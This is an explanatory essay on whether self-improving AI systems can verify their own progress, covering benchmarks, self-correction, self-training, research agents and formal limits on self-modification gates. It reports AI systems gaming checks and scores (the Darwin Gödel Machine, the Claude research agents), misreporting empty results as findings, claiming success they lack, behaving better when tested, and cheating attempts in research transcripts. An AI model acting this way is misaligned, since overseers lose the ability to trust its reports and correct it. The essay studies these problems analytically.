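A benchmark score can greatly overstate a model's ability to do real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two models in the title roughly tie on that index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on the real tasks, and neither met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of benchmarks. In each pair, one benchmark tests what a model knows about a field, and the other tests whether it can do the field's work. In all six pairs,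 the best score on the practical test was lower, by 35 to 83 points. Most of the pairs compare different models, so the sizes of these gaps are approximate.

Side effects are the hardest to rule out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, and a developer who tests it just on dangerous requests will see only the improvement. Nobody can list everything that might get worse, so any check covers only the damage that somebody thought to look for.

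### When checking is easier than producing

Some work is much easier to check than to do. In a satisfiability problem, for example, the task is to find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. With 50 variables there are about a quadrillion combinations, but anyone can check a proposed one by substituting it into the formula. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but a proof-checking program can then check it line by line. An engineer can find out whether a rewritten program is faster by timing both versions. Showing that the new version still gives the right output is harder, because a test suite covers only the cases someone put in it.

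Choosing a research direction offers no such shortcut, because the results may take years to arrive and nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) explains the difference by listing what an ordinary task supplies: a problem, a way of representing it, a goal, tools and an evaluator. A researcher may have to change any of these. For instance, if two explanations predict the same observations, more data of the same kind can't distinguish them, so the researcher needs to measure something else. A system that only searches for higher scores can't discover that its evaluator ignores something important.

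Researchers have begun to test a more modest skill, judging research directions that someone else has proposed. For SoundnessBench, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and compared models' verdicts with the reviewers' ratings of soundness. All twelve frontier models tested tended to be too optimistic. An AI that relied on such verdicts to choose its own projects would use a lot of computing power on bad ones.

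Confirming that a new model has kept the old one's values is harder still. Nobody can read values off the weights, so a developer has to infer them from behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in 3,000 test conversations drawn at random from ordinary use. The developer can then be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At ten million conversations a day, that could still mean nearly 10,000 bad ones daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Having the previous model judge the new one doesn't help much, because if the previous model's values have already drifted, it may approve a successor that has drifted in the same direction.

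### A ranking of verifiers

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that self-improving systems rely on, from the most reliable to the least.

| Verifier | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers, type systems | Applies only to what people can state formally |
| Execution feedback | Test suites, compilers, benchmarks | Wrong answers can pass, and systems eventually game any fixed test |
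| Learned judge | Reward models, language models that grade answers | Can't judge better than its own competence allows |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement between repeated answers | The easiest to game |

A formal verifier never accepts a false proof, so a system that relies on one can go through any number of rounds of self-improvement without counting an error as progress. A model's confidence in its own answers is easy to obtain for every task, but it is the weakest evidence. Chen and colleagues find that the most convincing self-improvement comes from systems that use the strongest verifiers. They describe this as a pattern they noticed across the papers, not a measured law.

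Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% aim at a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. They also counted 55 closed improvement loops across 22 fields and placed each field on a five-step scale by how people verify its practical work. Of these loops, 53 are in fields at the easy end of the scale, where people verify work with executable tests, simulations or the reproduction of published results. One is in a field that relies on laboratory work with instruments, and one is in a field that relies on expert judgement without a known right answer.

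Fields that are hard to check have fewer loops, and gaps in the models' knowledge don't seem to fully explain this. When Tan and colleagues controlled for knowledge in the 17 fields for which they had scores, difficulty of checking still predicted fewer loops (a partial correlation of −0.67). When they controlled for difficulty of checking instead, knowledge no longer clearly predicted the number of loops. Models know about as much about economics, law, history, philosophy and clinical decisions as about several fields with many loops, but those five fields have almost none.

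Seventeen fields is a small sample, and the count shows only where researchers have built loops. Loops might also work elsewhere, and researchers have good reason to start where checking takes little effort. Still, when Tan and colleagues extended their count in August 2026, all 33 new loops were in the easiest two categories.

### What a good check makes possible

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the best-known success. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found faster code for multiplying matrices, the main operation in training AI, as well as better scheduling for Google's data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Google put some of these discoveries to use in the infrastructure on which it develops AI. AlphaEvolve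 therefore contributed to the loop that RSI requires, though people chose the problems and wrote the evaluators.

Anthropic repeats a smaller test with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

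This result is unusually good evidence that an ability rose along with a score. The goal and the checks stayed fixed, running time is hard to dispute, broken code would have failed, and the improvement is far too large to be noise. But the test doesn't measure whether Claude can decide which model is worth training, and a 52-fold gain on one piece of code does not make AI research as a whole 52 times as fast.

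### Revising an answer without outside help

The simplest way to test a model's judgement of its own work is to ask it to reconsider an answer without giving it new information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had the models of the time answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed on mathematics, but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The wrong options there often looked plausible, and a request to look for mistakes may have pushed the model towards one of them.

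Earlier researchers had reported large gains from having models revise their own answers. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the answer key to stop the revisions once the model's answer was correct. When they used the answer key in the same way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The models could produce better answers on a second try but couldn't identify which answers needed revising.

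Newer models are better at correcting their own answers, mostly where checking is easy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on six benchmarks. On satisfiability problems, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, so revision raised its score by just over one point.

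A little algebra shows why revision can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a) × r − a × h

Revision helps only if *r/h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of answers that are right before revision, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils. For a model that is right half the time, *r* just has to exceed *h*. A model that is right 90% of the time has to correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

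Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates for 29 openly available models, on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.1-8B started at only 17% in mathematics, repaired 35% of its errors, spoiled 19% of its correct answers and still gained 25.5 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5%. It repaired 27% of its errors and spoiled only 2.5% of its correct answers, which is much better judgement, and ended slightly worse off, with 27 repairs against 31 spoiled answers. (Many of its chains of reasoning hit a length limit, so with more room it might have done better.)

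The same algebra shows what would happen if a model kept revising. If *r* and *h* stayed constant, accuracy would settle at

r / (r + h)

wherever it began. With Llama's rates, that is about 65%. Starting from 17%, accuracy would go to 43%, 55% and 60%, and level off near 65%. Starting from 90%, it would fall towards the same 65%. In reality the rates would change, since the easiest errors go first. But the example shows that more rounds can't take a system beyond the limit set by its judgement. To raise the limit, the system needs a better verifier.

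Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised their own work over ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. It rose again after a single outside check in the third round.

### Training on a model's own judgements

Training on bad judgements changes a model's weights, whereas a bad revision affects only one answer. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers, grades them itself and learns from the ones it graded highest. Researchers hope the model will get better at writing and grading at the same time.

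A model rewarded for agreement between its own answers can learn to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the answer to a problem is 19, and in ten attempts the model gives 17 seven times and 19 three times. Rewarding the majority answer makes 17 more likely on the next attempt, until the model gives it every time. Its agreement with itself has then risen from 70% to 100% while its accuracy has fallen from 30% to zero, and nothing inside the training loop would reveal the mistake. Chen and colleagues cite research that found this pattern in practice, with rewards based on confidence systematically favouring the mistakes a model was most confident about.

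A separate grader is a better judge than the system itself, but only if the two make different errors. Suppose two graders each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 10% do. Two copies of one model miss nearly the same faults, and models from different companies may not be fully independent either, since they learn from much of the same text.

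Models also tend to favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. This matters for RSI because people usually hope that a model's judgement will improve along with its other abilities.

Training on a model's own outputs can also fail because the outputs gradually lose variety. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model reproduces it at the same rate. If the next model trains on 1,000 documents written by the first, there is a 37% chance that none contains the fact. Once the fact has disappeared, later models can't recover it from their predecessors. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this process, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024.

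Defenders of self-training argue, with some justification, that this is an engineering problem, because developers can mix in real data, filter the model's outputs and check answers with code. Chen and colleagues conclude that a completely closed loop degrades, but that no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody has worked out how little outside information would be enough to prevent the degradation.

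A sound verifier isn't always enough either. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained to write code and rewarded only when its programs worked. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward was accurate throughout, so the fault lay in how training used it.

### Research agents and their scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own program, uses coding tests instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. The agent's developers found that it had gamed one of their checks, which reported success although the fault remained. A test score doesn't show whether the fault was fixed or the check was gamed, and the developers discovered the gaming only by looking at what the agent had changed.

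Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision shows the difficulty in more detail. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovered,

(result − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

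The models had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. If the weak teacher scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct answers, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, over 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

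Wen and colleagues then tried the agents' ideas elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, while a second worked on mathematics but not programming. They tested a third, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, and they tried only one simple way of getting judgements from the larger model. The 97% method may still work at full scale, but the experiment gives no evidence that it does.

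The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they didn't need the weak teacher. They also repeated runs with different random settings and kept those that scored highest by chance, which can make luck look like a discovery. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 100 will on average score about five points above the mean. The agents could ask for a score as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours.

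People had tried to make these tests hard to game, and they caught the problems by checking more than the scores. In a closed loop, an agent's trick would have counted as progress, and the next version would have inherited it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a different kind of failure, from a test in which Epoch AI asked models to run a pilot experiment. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about those models' abilities. This was a mistake in the set-up rather than a trick, and GPT-6 Astra failed to notice it when interpreting the results, which is when a researcher most needs to doubt their own work. In the November tests, Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

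*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as useful as one from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. Owen and Bye's one-line answer to the title question is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

### People misjudge their own gains too

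In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and after doing the work they still believed it had sped them up by nearly as much. Only the comparison with tasks done without AI showed that it had slowed them down.

The same method became harder to use as AI improved. METR's later follow-up suggested that AI was now speeding programmers up, but many of them no longer wanted to submit tasks they might have to do without it. They probably held back the tasks on which AI helped most, so the measured gain may have been too low. Self-reports remain unreliable in both directions, and researchers now have trouble finding a group that will work without AI for the controlled comparisons that could correct them.

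The programmers lacked external validation, which is evidence that the person or system under assessment neither produced nor can alter. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of RSI for robots. A robot may use its own verifier to decide which changes to keep, and may even modify it, but an evaluator that the robot can't read, train on or edit must judge any change to the verifier. Otherwise, the verifier could learn to meet its own standard without the robot improving. Zhou and colleagues found no robot in the research they surveyed that met the full definition.

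### How outside tests wear out

A test outside a system's control can still stop measuring improvement, most simply because the system reaches the top of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A successor twice as good would score about the same. According to Anthropic, scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, rose from about 20% to saturation in 15 months. METR had too few tasks longer than 16 hours, so it could say only that Mythos Preview handled tasks of "at least" that length.

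Benchmark questions and answers also leak into training data, because developers collect text from the public websites where they appear. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of the whole test. It will score about 64%, and an outsider can't distinguish the extra four points from ability. Fresh questions of the same difficulty would expose the difference, but they are expensive to write and stop being useful once they leak too.

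Some tests are faulty from the start. In October 2026, Epoch AI published verdicts on eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Faults matter most near the top of the scale. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and one that scores 99% probably had access to the key. A self-improving system that selects for higher scores would favour the model that scores 99%.

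Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers have found models remarking on this in their written reasoning. If a model behaves better when tested, the result is misleading, and adding more questions won't fix that because the model may recognise those too. The problem is worse when testing values than when testing skills, because a model can act polite and honest for the length of a test but can't fake the ability to find a proof.

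When a new test replaces a worn-out one, its scores aren't comparable with the old scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest either running earlier versions of the system on the new test or keeping a fixed set of tasks. Running the earlier versions is safer, since a fixed set will eventually leak or saturate, but it works only if the developer has kept them.

### Whether models could become reliable judges

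None of these results proves that a model must always judge its own work badly. Models have become good at many skills they first failed at, and research judgement may be another. To measure it, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unproductive turn. Different Claude models saw the session up to that point and proposed the next step. Another copy of Claude, which had seen how each session ended, then picked the better of the model's proposal and the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64% of the time. These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because the test included only moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. The rise over five months is more informative than either percentage, as long as the judge didn't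 favour answers that resembled its own.

A stronger case comes from a later Anthropic project, in which Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. Anthropic reports that the best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during its research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practised on. Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. These results partly address the doubts about transfer left by the weak-supervision experiment.

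This study is better evidence that AI can do research than that it can judge the results. People chose the benchmarks used to determine which methods worked, and Anthropic rejected a method for its side effects only if it damaged one of a limited set of abilities. Anthropic also didn't test whether the gains survived further extensive training. Claude Opus 4.8 did act as a judge when it searched about 1,600 transcripts of the research for cheating. It found attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%, which is a minimum because nobody knows how many it missed. Anthropic thinks it caught most of them, since the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

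Zhang offers another reason for hope. A small program can sometimes predict from a model's first answer whether revising it would help. When Qwen2.5-7B revised all its answers on the reading test, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%, but when it revised only the answers the program selected, its accuracy rose to 86.0%. On the causal reasoning test, however, the program blocked another model's revisions and eliminated the 28-point gain they would have produced. The results are exploratory, and the programs learned from answer keys. They suggest that models carry usable signals about their own errors, and that learning to interpret those signals requires outside evidence.

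Better evidence would come from cases where later events show whether a judgment was correct. In one such test, Anthropic ran its automatic code reviewer on past changes and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. The failures had already happened, so the result did not depend on a model's opinion. A fuller test would also count false alarms and include changes that the model itself had written, with the authorship hidden. A reliable judge would miss no more faults in its own work than in equally good work by others.

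The judge would also have to stay reliable on work that another system has optimised to get a high score from it, and being right about ordinary work does not guarantee this. Chen and colleagues cite research on reward models in which true quality first rises with the measured reward and then falls, as the system being trained learns to exploit the judge's errors. The judge should therefore be tested after a successor has trained against it, using results that neither could have seen. Chen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether training a model to be a better verifier escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

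There are also mathematical limits on what any check can guarantee, but an imperfect judge could still be useful. If a model passed such tests over several generations, a developer would have good grounds to let it approve routine changes. Retraining the model would reopen the question of whether to trust it, because the test results would be from the earlier version.

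## What can be proved about a gate on self-modification

A gate is a point where a person or program accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect. The test suites and model judges in today's research agents are gates, and they sometimes accept bad changes. The strictest gate would accept a change only with a mathematical proof that it is an improvement.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms, statements it may use without proof, which describe the hardware, the environment, the program's initial code and its goal. The goal is expressed as a "utility" formula that takes computing time into account.

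The search generates possible rewrites of the program along with attempted proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

utility of rewriting now > utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite that the search might find later. Schmidhuber shows that once the machine has proved this inequality, switching immediately is better than waiting for any alternative, if the axioms contain no contradiction. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

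Some of these proofs are easy. If a rewrite makes one subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast, changes nothing else and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating any utilities. Most useful changes are much harder to justify.

One difficulty is that the axioms must describe the world. To prove that a new language model would be more useful, the machine would need a formal definition of usefulness and a formal account of how people will use the model. That account would include assumed probabilities, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a proof based on them is no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

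The search also takes a very long time. Schmidhuber's initial method tries every possible proof-writing program and gives shorter ones more time. Suppose the language has ten instructions and the program that would write the required proof is 20 instructions long. The search can then take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. At a billion steps a second, that is about 3,000 years for each step the program runs. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one only after the slow searcher had found a proof that it should make the switch.

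Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds a limit that more computing cannot remove. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about such cases either, but engineers constantly adopt changes based on test results, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

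Finally, a rewrite of the proof searcher affects every later rewrite. To prove that such a change is worthwhile, the machine has to reason about decisions its successor will make from proofs that nobody has found yet.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving, in a proof system T, that opening it is safe. Its designers want it to be able to install a faster successor that follows the same rule. The successor will meet situations the original never considered, so the original can't check the successor's decisions one at a time. The original needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe really is safe.

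Anyone who relies on T believes this. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove it about a statement only if T can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "opening valve 7 is safe", and suppose T can prove that *if T proves valve 7 safe, then valve 7 is safe*. Let C be the sentence "If T proves C, then valve 7 is safe." Gödel had shown how to write sentences that refer to themselves in this way. The following argument can take place inside T.

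1. Suppose T proves C.
2. T can verify its own proofs, so T also proves that T proves C.
3. Combining C with the fact that T proves C gives "valve 7 is safe", so T proves that valve 7 is safe.
4. By the original supposition, valve 7 is therefore safe.
5. Steps 1 to 4 establish that if T proves C, valve 7 is safe. But that is C, so T has now proved C.
6. Since T has proved C, valve 7 is safe.

The argument uses no facts about the valve, so T would "prove" that opening it is safe even if doing so would blow up the plant. A system that could prove its own proofs reliable for every statement would prove every statement, including false ones. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can show its proofs are reliable only for statements it can already prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies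 this to self-modification and finds that a machine considering a rewrite cannot affirm that even the reasoning it used before the rewrite is sound.

Logicians have found several ways around the obstacle, each with a drawback. A system can often prove that a weaker one is free of contradiction. The standard axioms of mathematics, for example, can prove this about any finite selection of themselves. A machine could therefore approve a successor that used fewer axioms, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one. Yudkowsky compared this to telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide.

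Another possibility is to restrict the successor. If it may only search for proofs, and the original checks each one before acting, nobody has to trust the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests similarly limiting which parts of its own code a self-modifying machine may rewrite. Such a limit gives up some of what made the Gödel machine attractive.

Loosening the standard of trust can cause a different problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a "procrastination paradox" in which an agent must press a button at some point. The agent proves that its next version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. The next version proves the same thing about the version after that and also waits, and no version ever presses the button.

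*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle by design. It also finds that the logics usually used to model agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves.

Agents that reason with probabilities do not face the obstacle in this form, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results for them. An agent that chooses its whole plan of action in advance never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself, as long as the world rewards only what it does and not how its program works. But no realistic agent could plan everything in advance. For an agent that decides one step at a time, the proof must also assume that its separate decisions never leave it stuck with one combination when another would be better, an assumption Demski and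 colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

Engineers may not need a machine that trusts its own logic in general. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each change a system makes to itself carry a proof of particular properties. Language models could help write these proofs. A proof that a change never deletes a user's files is much easier to find than a proof that the change is the best one possible.

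### How small errors add up

A gate that works without proofs will make mistakes. If it passes 1% of harmful changes, the chance that it passes at least one of 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. In a self-improving system, later versions may inherit the damage.

To keep the total risk bounded, the false acceptance rate has to fall over time. If the gate passes the *n*th harmful change with probability 0.01/*n*², the rates are 1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on. Their sum stays below 0.01 × π²/6, which is less than 1.7%, however long the process runs.

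Rejecting everything would be safer still, but it would end all improvement. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore sets two conditions:

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

Here δₙ is the false acceptance rate at step *n*, and TPRₙ, the true positive rate, is the share of good changes the gate passes. The sum of the false acceptance rates must stay finite, and the expected number of accepted improvements must grow without limit.

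Scrivens proves that a gate cannot meet both conditions if it is a classifier, which sorts changes into "safe" and "unsafe" by their measured features. The theorem covers false acceptance rates that fall like 1/*n*^p with *p* greater than 1, including the schedule above. It assumes that any set of features found among good changes also occurs among harmful ones, and that the amount of this overlap stays the same.

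Suppose the gate scores every change, and the scores for good and harmful changes follow bell curves of the same width, with the good ones centred one standard deviation higher. To pass only 1% of harmful changes, the gate must set its cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the harmful average. That is 1.33 above the good average, so the gate also rejects most good changes. Under the 0.01/*n*² schedule, the cut-off rises as *n* grows, and the gate rejects a growing share of good changes.

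| Change number | Harmful changes passed | Good changes passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.24% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.327% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% |

Even if every proposal in an endless sequence were good, this gate would probably never accept one. The expected total number of acceptances is about 0.25.

The general proof rests on an inequality that holds at every step:

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

C and β depend on the overlap, and β is less than 1. In the bell-curve example, C can be about 2.7 and β two-thirds. With δₙ = 0.01/*n*², the share of good changes passed is then at most about 0.126/*n*^(4/3), and these limits add up to roughly 0.45. The true total, 0.25, is lower because the inequality is not exact. Combining several classifiers doesn't help, because a rule such as "accept if they all agree" is itself a classifier.

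The theorem has an exception when the false acceptance rate falls very slowly, for example like 1/(*n* × (ln *n*)²). The total is then still finite, and the best classifier may satisfy both conditions. Scrivens addresses this with a limit on accepted improvements that applies to any finite number of changes. If the false acceptance rates over a million changes are allowed to add up to 1, the best classifier in the bell-curve example accepts at most about 87 improvements. A gate that never passed a harmful change and accepted half of the good ones would accept about 500,000.

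### Where the proposed escape works

Scrivens gives an example of such a gate. It starts with a system that has been verified as safe, with a margin *m* before anything goes wrong, and assumes that moving the system's weights by a distance *d* can change its behaviour by at most *L* × *d*. Any move shorter than *m*/*L* must then be safe, because it uses up less than the whole margin. The gate accepts every change that stays inside the ball of radius *m*/*L* around the starting weights and rejects everything else.

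This appears to contradict the impossibility theorem, whose overlap assumption rules out a region like the ball, which contains good changes and no harmful ones. Both results can hold only if the classifier works from a summary that doesn't show exactly whether a change falls inside the ball, while the other gate measures the change itself. A classifier given the distance from the starting point could do just as well as that gate. The important difference between gates is therefore whether they can identify a region with no harmful changes, whatever method they use.

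Scrivens tested the idea on the small language model GPT-2 by making random changes to a set of added weights. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes inside the ball were safe. The gate rejected all 100 changes outside it, although 92 of them were also safe. Scrivens estimated *L* by sampling, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The formula would have given a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, so the test did not check the boundary that the theorem provides.

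The ball is also small. In calculations for four transformers, the design behind most language models, it had room for about two to twelve training steps. A system could keep making accepted changes forever without leaving the ball, because the second condition concerns the number of changes, not how much they achieve. To go further, someone has to verify a new starting point with the demanding kind of check that the ball was meant to avoid. Scrivens reports experiments with chains of balls in a companion paper.

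### A candidate that defeats any automatic gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies even to gates with no statistical uncertainty. A gate is "sound" if it accepts only real improvements and "complete" if it accepts all of them. If candidates can be arbitrary programs, no gate that is a computer program and always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

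Suppose the task is to output 1, and the current agent outputs 0. Someone proposes a replacement that works as follows.

1. Run the gate on the current agent and this replacement.
2. If the gate accepts the replacement, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, output 1.

If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement is no better than the current agent, and if the gate rejects it, the replacement would have been an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computing, allows the replacement to run the gate on its own code. The gate always finishes, so the replacement does too.

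A search program has an easier task than a gate, since it only has to find one improvement when the list of proposals contains one, but it runs into the same difficulty. Moser and colleagues construct a list with a single self-referring candidate, followed by endless copies of the current agent. The candidate fails if the search picks it, but is the only improvement on the list if the search picks anything else or stops without picking anything.

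The theorem also rules out a randomised gate that always finishes and is right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate. If such a gate existed, another program could work through all its possible coin flips and follow the majority, which would make that program a perfect gate without randomness. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the candidate it fails on harder to build, but that candidate still exists. Moser and colleagues checked their main theorems in Lean, a computer proof system.

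A gate can easily be sound or complete alone, since rejecting every change makes it sound and accepting every change makes it complete. A gate that requires proofs, like the Gödel machine's, can also be sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

A guarantee of both kinds is possible again when the number of proposals and their running time are limited. Suppose the search considers at most 100 proposals, runs each for at most a million steps, and counts a candidate as failing if it has not finished by then. The search can then try them all. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than a million steps, so it runs out of time and fails.

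This guarantee applies only to the score within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show that this score can mislead. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. The next version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and gets one wrong. Its measured score rises to 1, while its true score, which ignores the time limit, falls from 10 to 9. After five such updates, the agent solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Its measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and its true score has halved, even though the gate applied its rule correctly every time and nobody gamed the test. Occasional checks with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

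### Successors that change the rules

Moser and colleagues and Scrivens both take the gate's place in the process for granted, but a self-improving system might propose changes to its gate. Lu separates changes made within a fixed set of rules from changes to the rules. If a successor uses a better method to search for solutions but must satisfy the same checker under the same permissions, the checker's reliability doesn't depend on that method. If the successor replaces the checker, someone must establish again that the new one accepts only correct work. It isn't enough to confirm that the new checker's code is in the right format or that it gives higher scores.

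Lu demonstrates this with programs that repair small logical formulas. With eight inputs and full editing permissions, feedback from failed attempts reduced the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to about 10, without changing which problems the system could solve. Permission to edit more of the program let the system solve problems it could not solve before. An observer who saw only a higher success rate could not have told whether it came from feedback or from broader permissions.

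Lu also gives a rule for choosing between an old and a new version. Run both on *m* fresh tasks, with scores from 0 to 1, and accept the new version only if its average advantage exceeds

√(2 × ln(1/δ) / m)

The chance of accepting a version that is no better on average is then at most δ. With δ set to 1% and a cut-off of 5 percentage points, the gate needs about 3,700 tasks. Under the 0.01/*n*² schedule, the 500th decision needs about 13,600. A change with a true advantage of 10 points would still pass at least 99% of the time.

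A gate of this kind can satisfy both of Scrivens's conditions, since good and harmful changes overlap less as the number of tasks grows. His theorem treats the overlap as fixed, whereas an engineer can often reduce it by testing more. This is the most useful way around the theorem for ordinary engineering, but it works only for harms that lower the average score. The gate would easily pass a change that raises the average score and causes a disaster once in ten million uses.

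The tasks must also be new for each decision. Lu describes a hidden test that contains one of 100 possible tasks, with 100 candidates that each solve a different one. The first candidate has a 1% chance of passing. But each rejection rules out one task, so if the system keeps submitting candidates, one will eventually pass, even though the test stays secret. New tasks don't help if the test measures the wrong thing, and a larger sample only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

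### What this means for real systems

Löb's theorem has little direct effect on today's AI companies, because none of them relies on a proof that a successor is trustworthy when deciding to train it. The theorem is an obstacle to a machine proving that all its descendants are safe before letting them act.

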